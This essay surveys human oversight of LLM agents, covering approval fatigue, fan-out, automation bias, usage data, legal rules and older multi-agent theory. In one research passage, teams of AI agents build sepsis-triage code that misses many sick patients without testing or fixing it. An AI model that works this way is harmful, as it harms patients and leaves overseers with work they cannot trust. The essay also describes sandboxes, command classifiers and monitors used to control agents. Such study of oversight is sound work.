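Asking people more questions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers who tire and start to approve without looking, and finds that the system is safest when it escalates only some decisions. The best rate for real reviewers is unknown. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a way to use people's attention better, by involving them only when the risk is high. The paper, from May 2026, found no product that did this, although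 Claude Code's auto mode now comes close.

### Delay, other people and the return of control

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until a person, a more senior agent or another system responds. Friday also waited for a response in this way before it had a time limit. Waiting does little harm if a coding agent stops overnight and nobody needs its work until morning. But it is a poor rule for Ana's assistant, which may be asking about a fare that expires in an hour. Under a planned strategy, the assistant could pay a small fee to hold the fare, ask her, and buy the ticket just before the hold ends if she has not replied.

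Neither threshold formula has a term for the time a reply takes. The typical rules also omit the burden on third parties, such as Ana's sister waiting at the airport, which was the main reason for building the transfer-of-control model. Mirsky and colleagues regard the choice between acting, asking, waiting and handing over control as an established problem in adjustable autonomy, and suggest using the old models to govern LLM agents. Those models would need to account for tools with uncertain results, permissions, and whether an action can be undone. Orchestration software would also have to track unfinished commitments, so that a failure leads to new arrangements with the people affected, not just another model call.

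A person can also take control from the agent. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user does the work directly. Either can leave a task half done. If Ana presses "stop" after the assistant has cancelled one hotel and before it has booked another, the system has to abort, finish the step or undo it, and a stop button alone does not determine which. When the user is a collaborator, Feng and colleagues require that control can pass in both directions and that the user and agent share a record of progress. Approval prompts do not meet these requirements, because the user can only answer yes or no and the agent keeps control of the work.

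Being able to stop an agent matters more as the agent does more between exchanges with the user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, found that users of more autonomous agents rely less on correcting them during an exchange and more on setting limits beforehand or stopping them afterwards. In some cases, users' only control was to switch off the whole capability.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes ways to measure a handover. Testers would record whether the agent asked at the right moment, how much information it passed on, and what it did during the delay. They would also record separately how long the person took to acknowledge the handover and how long they took to gain competent control. For example, Ana might tap a notification within ten seconds and then need ten minutes to find out which of her bookings still exist.

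## How many agents one person can supervise

If Ana needs ten minutes to find out what her assistant has done, she loses ten minutes. For someone running several agents at once, the same delay limits how many they can keep busy. Researchers studying human control of robots worked out a simple estimate of this limit in the early 2000s.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots, or other agents, that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot goes on working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, how long the user must then spend on it to get it going again. Fan-out (FO) is

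FO = (NT + IE) / IE = NT/IE + 1

Suppose the online shop's owner uses coding agents that each run unattended for 20 minutes and then need 4 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. While the first agent runs, the owner can spend 4 minutes on each of the other five and return to the first just as it stops. If each agent needs 10 minutes of attention, perhaps because the owner has to work out what it has changed, fan-out falls to 20/10 + 1 = 3.

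More autonomy does not always raise fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders in formal logic and then runs for a long time without help. Writing the orders could take so long that the user would be worse off. The shop's owner would have the same problem with an agent that needed a ten-page specification for every job.

The "plus one" depends on whether an agent keeps working while its user attends to it. In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time a robot is active by the time its user spends interacting with it. A car moves while its driver steers and can hardly be neglected, so a person can drive only one. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up and then runs for months. A coding agent that has stopped to wait for an answer is more like the factory robot, so the owner in the first example has six agents but only five are working at any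 moment.

### What the formula leaves out

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and they set short goals because they did not trust the robots with long ones. How long an agent can run in a test is therefore a poor guide to how long a sensible person would leave it alone.

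Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention next, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. If every other agent adds half a minute to each of the owner's 4-minute visits, the owner can manage four agents instead of six. With five, each visit would take 6 minutes and a full round would take 30 minutes, but each agent would be ready for its next visit 26 minutes after the last one began.

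The formula also assumes that agents stop in an orderly sequence. If running times and visits instead vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes (with exponential distributions), a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of nearly six minutes whenever one of the six agents stops. On average, about four agents are working instead of five, even though the owner is idle for a fifth of the day. With three agents, the average wait is about a minute and a half. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated several operators controlling a set of robots and likewise found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

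A queue causes more delay when the agents depend on each other. If two coding agents are changing the same part of the shop's website, a question from one can hold up both.

The most serious omission is the quality of the checks. If the owner spends one minute on each visit instead of four, fan-out rises from 6 to 21, regardless of what the owner misses as a result. It also rises if the agents work more slowly, since they then take longer to need help. Olsen and Goodrich knew that a robot could appear effective by closing in quickly on its target while driving into a dead end. The shop's owner has even less information to judge by, because an agent that has misdiagnosed a fault produces code and positive progress reports just like one that has found it.

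### Automation bias

People also check less well when a machine is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It causes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's advice despite contradictory evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

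The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator has to watch for faults, but after about half an hour even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual, after months without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

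These ironies get worse as fan-out rises. An owner with six agents on a 24-minute cycle makes 15 checks an hour, or 120 in an eight-hour day. If one result in a hundred contains a serious mistake, the owner has to find about one mistake a day among 120 results that look much the same. Better agents would make serious mistakes rarer and let the owner supervise more agents, and both changes would make each mistake harder to find.

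### Approvals and interruptions in practice

The largest published body of data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its API. For Claude Code, the paper divides the work into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it stops.

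In the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

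This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful watching. Someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, because the agent already stops for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also have harder tasks. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Judging whether experienced users supervised better would require knowing how many harmful actions users failed to stop, which the study does not measure.

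In the data from customers' software, a person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible.

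Turn lengths give a rough idea of fan-out. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who needed 45 seconds to read and answer each result could keep two such agents going. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, nearly double the figure for the previous autumn. A person who needed five minutes to check each result could run ten agents with turns that long. Few people could do this, because nearly all turns were far shorter.

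In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. For many people, supervising an agent now takes up half the working week. The approval figures are already dated because they predate Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic describes as a compromise between manual review and having no guardrails. Auto mode saves users many routine checks but also gives them less practice at checking, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

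### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

A person can get around this limit by supervising a single agent that supervises the rest. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, draw on the economics of firms to explain why this has limits too. As a firm grows, monitoring and coordination cost more, and the firm cannot copy its good managers. A software company can copy an AI manager as often as it likes, but the person at the top still has limited attention.

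A team may also neglect problems that a single agent would have dealt with. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's classic 1968 experiments, people were slower to help in an emergency when they believed others were present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in teams of Claude models.

In the main test, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between patients' lives and the budget. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the other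 73 at $500 each, which comes to $1,445 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues had either a single agent or a team of agents write programs to detect sepsis. The team had a project manager and eight coders. Each coder wrote one part, and the coders could not message each other. Most combinations of model and arrangement were run about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

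Another model then read the transcripts to check whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these things less often. The table compares four changes to the basic team, with results averaged across the models. The last column gives the advantage that remained after adjusting statistically for these three behaviours.

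| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Extra cases after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

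The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it change any file. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The lead seems to have helped mainly by getting someone to test and repair the program. The document barely changed how often agents tested, and probably just made them more cautious. Using both was the most reliable, while the lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models.

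Having other agents review each coder's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider safety. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system. A human supervisor who signs off each piece of work separately may leave the same gap. Asking which agent has run the complete system on real cases, and what it found, may be a better use of the supervisor's time.

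The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but not conclusive. The model that labelled the transcripts was given the outcome of each run, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. So a supervisor cannot predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how the same kind of team did on another task.

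A third set of tests, on consulting proposals, included ethically dubious requests such as help with evading sanctions. An independent ethics lead made the Opus 4.1 team's proposals more ethical than the single agent's, according to the model that scored them. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so it is not known whether other companies' models behave the same way.

### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

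In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that mathematicians needed months to verify. The agents translated a simplified version of his argument into Lean, a language in which every step has to be explicit. According to Anthropic, they took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

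One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed dozens of agents for 11 days, an unusually large number for one person by the standards of fan-out. His mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions about priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, records that humans wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

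This was possible because Lean checked the work, so Peng did not have to. At ten seconds a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 18 years to read the proof. Lean checks each step mechanically, so it does not miss errors through fatigue or accept a step because it looks plausible. An agent could make any number of mistakes as long as it eventually found a proof that Lean accepted.

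Lean did not keep the agents coordinated. In the early attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which statements depend on which others and which are ready to prove. Agents also usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. This saved effort, because Lean can reject a bad proof without revealing that the statement itself is false.

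A person still has to check that the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem and that the proof relies only on accepted assumptions, but these checks are short. A separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed in September why the checks are worth making. The security company had found a bug that made Lean treat the same text as both empty and not empty. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so its researchers could "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core of Lean that verifies proofs, and the false proof needed an extra axiom, which anyone could have seen by asking Lean to list the axioms.

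*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a November run at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours with no human steering. The agents had some help from the first project, including 47 results it had already proved. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

Automatic checks replaced the human supervisor. Lean checked the mathematics, but it could not detect whether an agent was doing something harmful on its computer. Anthropic therefore kept each agent in a sandbox without internet access, had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, and had a second monitor review the actions afterwards.

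Few jobs have a checker as good as Lean. The shop's owner can run tests, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. In the sepsis task, a computer can count the missed patients exactly but cannot settle how much a hospital should spend to find one more. Even in mathematics, a correct proof may be poor in other respects. Most of the 13 million lines are machine-written, and they are not yet in a form suitable for Lean's main library.

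### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and triaging emergency patients, so the Article would not normally apply to the shop's coding agents. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

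The EU AI Act does not limit how many systems one person may oversee. Its closest equivalent to a staffing rule requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, and even this rule has exceptions. A hospital could therefore assign one nurse to six triage agents or to 60. A nurse overseeing 60 could still stop them but would rarely know when to do so. Making overseers aware of automation bias would also help little if instructions do not prevent it, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded.

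An AI safety lead would not satisfy Article 14, because the overseers have to be human. It could still help the human overseers by telling them where to look.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary and deals more directly with agents. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can do and decide which steps need human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias and advises regular checks that human oversight still works. Requiring approval only at chosen steps fits the evidence better than requiring it for every action, because it saves people's attention for a few decisions. If only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a person could give each one some thought.

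Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest here, but it is probably right, and neither the EU nor Singapore asks for approval of every action. Anthropic proposes asking instead whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. That is a better test, but only if someone measures how well they do it. An organisation could plant known mistakes in its agents' work and record how many its overseers catch when each supervises three, six or 12 agents. This would be a much better basis for setting staff numbers than the fan-out formula, in which a missed mistake counts as time saved.

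## Agentic AI and centaurs in older multi-agent terms

How many overseers a group of agents needs is a question of organisation, and multi-agent researchers were designing organisations of programs long before language models used tools. They also had terms for what happens inside an agent, for the promises agents make to one another, and for mixed groups of people and programs. Most ideas in agentic AI correspond to one of these older terms, though rarely exactly.

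| Newer idea | Older counterpart | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM agent's prompt and plan | Belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent stores its beliefs, its goals and the goals it has committed to | The cycle of updating, choosing and acting | Beliefs that software can look up, and rules for giving up a goal |
| Tools | Artifacts: shared objects, such as a calendar, that agents use and observe | A defined way to act on the world | In most cases, a lasting state that several agents can see |
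| Supervisor, consultant and worker | Organisational models such as agent-group-role and MOISE+ | Roles that exist apart from whoever fills them | Formal rules about authority and duties |
| Supervisor, consultant and worker | Interface, task and information agents | Division of work by function | A place for whoever is in charge |
| Instructions in a prompt | Norms: obligations, permissions and prohibitions | Guidance about what an agent ought to do | An account of what counts as a violation and what follows from it |
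| An agent's promise in a message | Social commitments between agents | The wording | A record that outlasts the conversation |
| Centaur | Holon: a whole that is also part of a larger whole | Outsiders deal with a single unit | The claim that the parts merge |
| Human-AI team | Human-agent collective | Separate members, with control that can shift between them | Very little |

### Prompts, plans and the BDI model

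The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people decide what to do. Beliefs are an agent's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are the situations it would like to bring about, and intentions are the desires it has committed to achieving. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, tried to connect the formal theory with working systems, because the two had developed almost separately. A year later, Rao (1996) still found a large gap between them. Reasoning in the full logics was too complex, so programmers had stored beliefs, desires and intentions as ordinary data structures. They could therefore call an entry in a list a "belief" without thinking that the program believed anything.

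If Ana's travel assistant were a BDI agent, it would follow the cycle that Botti describes. It would update its beliefs (the 9:40 has seats), generate options from them, filter those options into an intention (book the 9:40), and act. It would keep that intention until it had bought the ticket, the flight had sold out, or a more important goal had come up. This would prevent it from replanning the whole trip whenever a fare changed, and from pursuing a flight it could no longer book.

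An LLM agent goes through a similar cycle, but its beliefs, desires and intentions are mixed together in one text. The prompt may contain "The 9:40 has seats", "keep it under €400" and "I'll book the 9:40", with no labels that let the software distinguish them. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the agent's internal state as a frozen language model plus an opaque context window, with no structured beliefs to which rules of inference could be applied. A developer can look up whether a BDI agent believes that the flight has seats, but can only ask an LLM agent, and the text it generates in reply may not match whatever determines its next action.

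Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, make a related comparison with the expert systems of the 1980s. Adding a new fact to such a system changed the answers for every later user. If someone tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this in the current conversation, but the next user gets the old answer. An agent with external memory can save the fact, which narrows the difference, but it may keep the old note alongside the new one. A well-built belief store would resolve the contradiction.

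An explicit goal also makes it easier for an agent to decide when to stop. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes a BDI agent looking for a flight from Amsterdam to Paris. The agent can give up once it has tried every route within a certain corridor, so it never books a trip through Rome. Dignum and Dignum doubt that LLM agents cope well with several numerical limits at once. Models have improved since then, but an agent can still ignore a limit in its prompt unless other software enforces it.

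Some researchers combine language models with BDI. Bădică and colleagues describe ChatBDI, in which a language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions while a conventional BDI program provides the structure. In NatBDI, beliefs and plans are written as sentences, and a language model checks whether the current beliefs meet a plan's conditions. If no plan fits, the system uses behaviour it has learned by trial and error. BDI thus seems more useful for building LLM agents than for describing existing ones.

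Researchers in the older field also gave more thought to what agents act on. In the "agents and artifacts" model, a shared document is an object with operations, such as locking a section, and a visible state, such as whether that section is locked. Most LLM tools are simpler. The LLM reads a plain-language description of a function, writes a call to it and gets a result back. Bădică and colleagues point out that this approach handles new situations better but is harder to verify. A lock would help two coding agents working on the same page of the online shop. The Fermat project's shared platform, Prove2Me, served a similar purpose.

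### Roles and organisations

In the late 1990s, Jacques Ferber and Olivier Gutknecht proposed the agent-group-role model, which describes an organisation without specifying how its members work internally. Agents play roles within groups, and two agents can communicate only if they share a group. The topic groups in TB-CSPN, the Petri-net design for coordinating the three roles, are similar. But agent-group-role has no built-in ranking, so "supervisor" and "worker" would be only role names.

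MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced in 2002, adds a ranking of roles and has three parts. The structural part lists the roles, which roles have authority over others, and how many agents may hold each. The functional part breaks a shared goal into smaller ones and groups these into "missions". The third part specifies which roles may, or must, take on which missions. The designer of the flood control room could specify that there is exactly one duty officer, that the officer has authority over the route planner, that no agent may both plan a route and check it, and that the officer must decide on every report of trapped people.

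The scheme of supervisors, consultants and workers leaves most of this open. But it suggests what kind of entity should fill each role, and the older models are neutral on that by design. Someone building a real control room would want to use both the scheme and the older models.

In older software, the program usually enforced an agent's role, but an LLM agent's role is often just a sentence in its prompt. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) reports that in CAMEL, an early system in which two language models instruct each other, the models sometimes swapped roles by accident, repeated useless instructions or got stuck exchanging messages forever. Permissions set outside the model make a role more robust. The safety lead in the sepsis experiment, for instance, had both a title and permission to change any file.

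Katia Sycara and her colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University classified agents differently in the 1990s. In their system, RETSINA, interface agents dealt with the user, task agents made plans and carried them out, and information agents fetched data from various sources. In the flood, the program that displays records to the duty officer would be an interface agent, the route planner a task agent, and the program that reads the river gauges an information agent.

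The language model acting as consultant falls between two of these types because it both interprets incoming messages and presents them to the officer. A worker is narrower than a task agent, which could form its own plan and ask other agents for what it needed. The supervisor has no counterpart, since Sycara's types describe what programs do for a user who remains in charge from outside. One current assistant can do all three jobs in a single loop. Developers now split these jobs mainly to limit what each part can see or do, and less because one program could not manage them all.

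### Instructions, norms and commitments

In multi-agent research, a norm is an obligation, permission, prohibition or convention that helps coordinate agents who could act otherwise. Dignum and Dignum stress that norms matter most when someone breaks one. For example, everyone accepts that the partner of a woman about to give birth will break the speed limit on the way to the hospital. A car that cannot exceed the limit follows a constraint rather than a norm, so it makes no exception for such an emergency.

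Ana can give her assistant either a constraint or a norm. A payment card that works only for refundable fares is a constraint. The instruction "Buy refundable fares" is closer to a norm, which the assistant might sensibly break if the last seat before the wedding is non-refundable. But the instruction leaves out much of what a full norm would specify, such as who can excuse a violation and whether the assistant has to report it.

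*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the multi-agent definition of a norm does not fit language models at all, because it presupposes that a designer has built a mechanism for handling norms into the agents. With language models, as with animals, researchers may not know what the mechanism is. This is a good reason not to infer that a model has adopted a norm just because it behaves as the norm requires. Not knowing the mechanism is less of an obstacle for engineers, who can write the norm outside the model and check the agent's behaviour against it. Some systems already use a second language model for this check.

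Norms can also arise without a designer. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Ashery and colleagues in which large groups of LLM agents developed shared naming conventions on their own, and a minority of agents could change them. Knowing the norms that developers wrote may therefore not be enough to predict how a group of agents will behave.

A social commitment is more specific than a norm. It binds one agent, the debtor, to do something for another, the creditor, often on some condition. An agent can drop a private intention when its priorities change, but normally only the creditor can release the debtor from a commitment. *Formal Methods in DAI*, a textbook chapter on logics for agents by Singh, Rao and Georgeff, has a section on social commitments.

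Ana's assistant may tell a hotel that she will arrive by ten, then lose the plan when other work fills its context window, while the hotel is still holding the room. A message such as "I'll confirm by noon" reads like a commitment, but no software will track it unless the harness records who promised what to whom, and by when. Recording commitments is one of the easiest older ideas to add to an LLM agent.

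Older multi-agent research also labelled messages by their purpose. A US defence research programme that began around 1990 concluded that agents from different makers needed three shared languages: one for representing knowledge, one for defining the vocabulary, and one for distinguishing a question from a request or an offer. LLM agents now use plain English for all three purposes, though less precisely. Dignum and Dignum give the example of someone who wants to avoid a visitor and has an agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. In the older languages, the first agent could mark its question as a request for what the host's agent already had on record. An LLM agent might instead ask the visitor and explain who wanted to know.

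### The centaur as a holon

Arthur Koestler coined "holon" in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) for anything that is a whole in itself and also part of something larger, like a cell in an organ or a person in a family. Engineers later adopted the term for factories and for multi-agent systems, where a holon is a group of agents that outsiders treat as a single agent.

A centaur fits the idea of a holon well. The route planner can treat the duty officer and her software as a single supervisor, regardless of which of them chose the destination. Treating a centaur as a holon also avoids the hardest question about centaurs, because a holon's parts can remain agents. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi make the stronger claim that the partners in a centaur merge into a new entity, which the idea of a holon does not support.

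Work on holonic multi-agent systems in the late 1990s allowed for several degrees of unity. At one end, a group's members kept all their autonomy and cooperated. At the other, they merged into one new agent. In between, they gave up part of their autonomy to a "head" that represented the group. Most human-AI pairs called centaurs are probably of the middle kind, with the person as head. This seems to describe the officer who signs the directive better than either "organism" or "ecosystem" does.

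However, "holon" is too broad to replace "centaur". Koestler applied it to both organs and social groups, so a company is a holon too. A holon also does not need to include a human.

Human-agent collectives are closer to what most people now build. In *Human-agent collectives* (2014), Nicholas Jennings and colleagues used the term for close partnerships in which people are sometimes in charge with agents supporting them, and sometimes the reverse. These roles can change during a job. A person may be called away and become less involved, or an agent may ask for help with something unexpected. Jennings and colleagues called for research on flexible autonomy, teams that disband after one job, incentives for socially desirable behavior, and records that let people check joint human-machine decisions. All four are still active problems for agentic AI, and work on flexible autonomy draws on the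 older idea of adjustable autonomy.

Lasting for only a single decision is a difficulty for a centaur but not for a collective, because a collective does not have to be an agent itself.

### How far the centaur distinction has spread

The chess survey by Ciancarini and Pareschi is the clearest attempt to apply the distinction between centaurs and multi-agent systems to other people's research. It classifies 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026. Nineteen of them fall into a mixed category of hybrids, centaurs and systems with several components, which the survey proposes to divide by where the combination takes place:

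- Inside one program. AlphaZero combines a trained neural network with a search through possible moves, and no human is involved.
- Between separate people and programs, as in a multi-agent system.
- Within a joint decision, as in a centaur.

Ciancarini and Pareschi devised this division after classifying the studies and did not apply it to them, so they cannot say how many of the 19 are centaurs. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it as a coding scheme. Such a test matters because Pareschi's own classification of a robot swarm changed within a year.

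The survey is also weak evidence of wider adoption, since Pareschi helped create the distinction. The organisational theory that includes a centaur mode of supervision comes from the same small group. There is no good evidence yet that independent researchers use the distinction widely, and in management research "centaur" has nearly the opposite meaning.

Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues describe a close human-AI partnership in older multi-agent terms. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, they want analysts and AI agents to become "interdependent cognitive partners", which sounds like a centaur. They build on BDI and on VOWELS, an established framework that describes a multi-agent system by its agents, environment, interactions and organisation. They add a U for the user, which makes the user another participant in the system.

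### Is "agentic AI" just a new name?

Botti considers "agentic AI" a new name for intelligent agents and "multiagentic" an unnecessary synonym for "multi-agent". He points out that IBM's example of an "agentic" system, a smart home with separate agents for its devices, is an ordinary multi-agent system. His main worry is that people who think the idea is new will not look for earlier work on it and will repeat its mistakes. Bădică and colleagues also call the new terms buzzwords.

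Botti is largely right about the concepts, but the old methods may not work unchanged. For example, the classic standards for messages between agents defined a sincere statement partly by what the sender believed, and an LLM agent has no list of beliefs to check. Researchers can reuse the distinction between a question and a request, but they need a new way to verify that agents respect it.

Dignum and Dignum care more about bringing back the tools than about the name. They compare ten established concepts with current practice and judge six to be missing or nearly so, including negotiation, norms, and trust and reputation. They rate the other four, such as communication and joint planning, as weak. One of their examples is an auction in which each lorry's agent calculates the cost of delivering a parcel given its current route, and the lowest bid wins. The company can add or remove lorries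 without redesigning anything, and no central planner has to know every route.

Their verdicts are a little harsh. Bădică and colleagues list debate, negotiation and bidding among the ways LLM agents already collaborate, and Google DeepMind's untested 2026 proposal for delegation includes tenders and reputations. Dignum and Dignum also admit that their research community has communicated its work badly. They would start from a traditional agent, let a language model fill in particular parts, and have the agent check that each result is the one it expected.

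La Malfa and colleagues make a more specific charge, and Michael Wooldridge, co-author of the 1995 survey that defined agents by four properties, is one of them. They accept that language models can be reactive and proactive, but not that they are social by nature. Developers train them to answer users, not to deal with other agents, and the models are poor at keeping track of what others know and want. What looks like cooperation often comes from an orchestrator that passes messages around. Three surveys of the literature support their other complaints:

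- Environments: in about 110 papers that tested such systems, most environments consisted of text and were supposed to be deterministic, although the models themselves are not.
- Timing: they found only 22 works that dealt explicitly with agents acting at their own pace, while one list of papers on multi-agent LLM systems had more than 1,400 entries.
- Emergent behaviour: of more than 60 papers that mentioned it, only a few defined a clear way to measure it.

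Their standard for social ability is higher than the 1995 standard, which required only interaction through a common language. A 1990s agent that followed a fixed bidding procedure would probably fail it too. The surveys also cover work only up to spring 2025, and agents have since worked in parallel on a much larger scale, as in the Fermat project. The complaint about timing is still useful to designers, because one agent may send new data before another has finished with the last batch. Something then has to store the new data or tell the sender to wait. A fixed sequence of model calls avoids this problem only by making the agents take turns.

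According to La Malfa and colleagues, defenders of current practice reply that simple orchestration is enough for complex work. They may be right, but in saying so they partly concede the argument. Several copies of a model that answer a question by majority vote may give an excellent answer without being a multi-agent system in any interesting sense.

#### The reply from general competence

The best argument that something important has changed is that agents can now do more. Experts had to supply the older systems with knowledge rule by rule, which was so laborious that engineers called it the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". A travel agent program with no rule about strikes would fail when one happened. A language model has learned a lot about strikes, trains and hotels without anyone writing it down for Ana's trip.

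Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that self-driving cars and chess engines also plan, act and observe in a loop, but that LLM agents are general-purpose. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, also see a change in groups of agents, which once exchanged simple data about their states and can now reason together about meaning. Botti also accepts that language models have made agents far more flexible.

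In a conference keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) says language models have given "new life to our old dream". The field began with the idea of a team of experts solving a problem together that none could solve alone. He says DeepMind's co-Scientist, a research system, has exactly the structure that researchers imagined decades ago. This is compatible with the criticisms he signed in 2025, since a system can revive an old design and still handle parts of it badly.

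A drawback of general competence is that the agent always does something, even when it should stop and ask. Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent that books flights for conference trips. It books sensible flights for one trip, but for the next it picks a return flight on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale. A more limited agent that found no suitable flight would have stopped and asked. Before anyone notices the mistake, other agents may have booked taxis and hotels around it.

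It may also reduce the need for teams. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same and changed only how the agents coordinated. As their title suggests, a team can lose its advantage when a single model is strong enough. Wooldridge's team of experts makes sense if each member knows something the others do not, but copies of one model share the same training. The remaining reasons to split a job among copies are that it is too large for one context window, that the copies should have different permissions, or that one should check another's work.

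#### Doubts about "agent" itself

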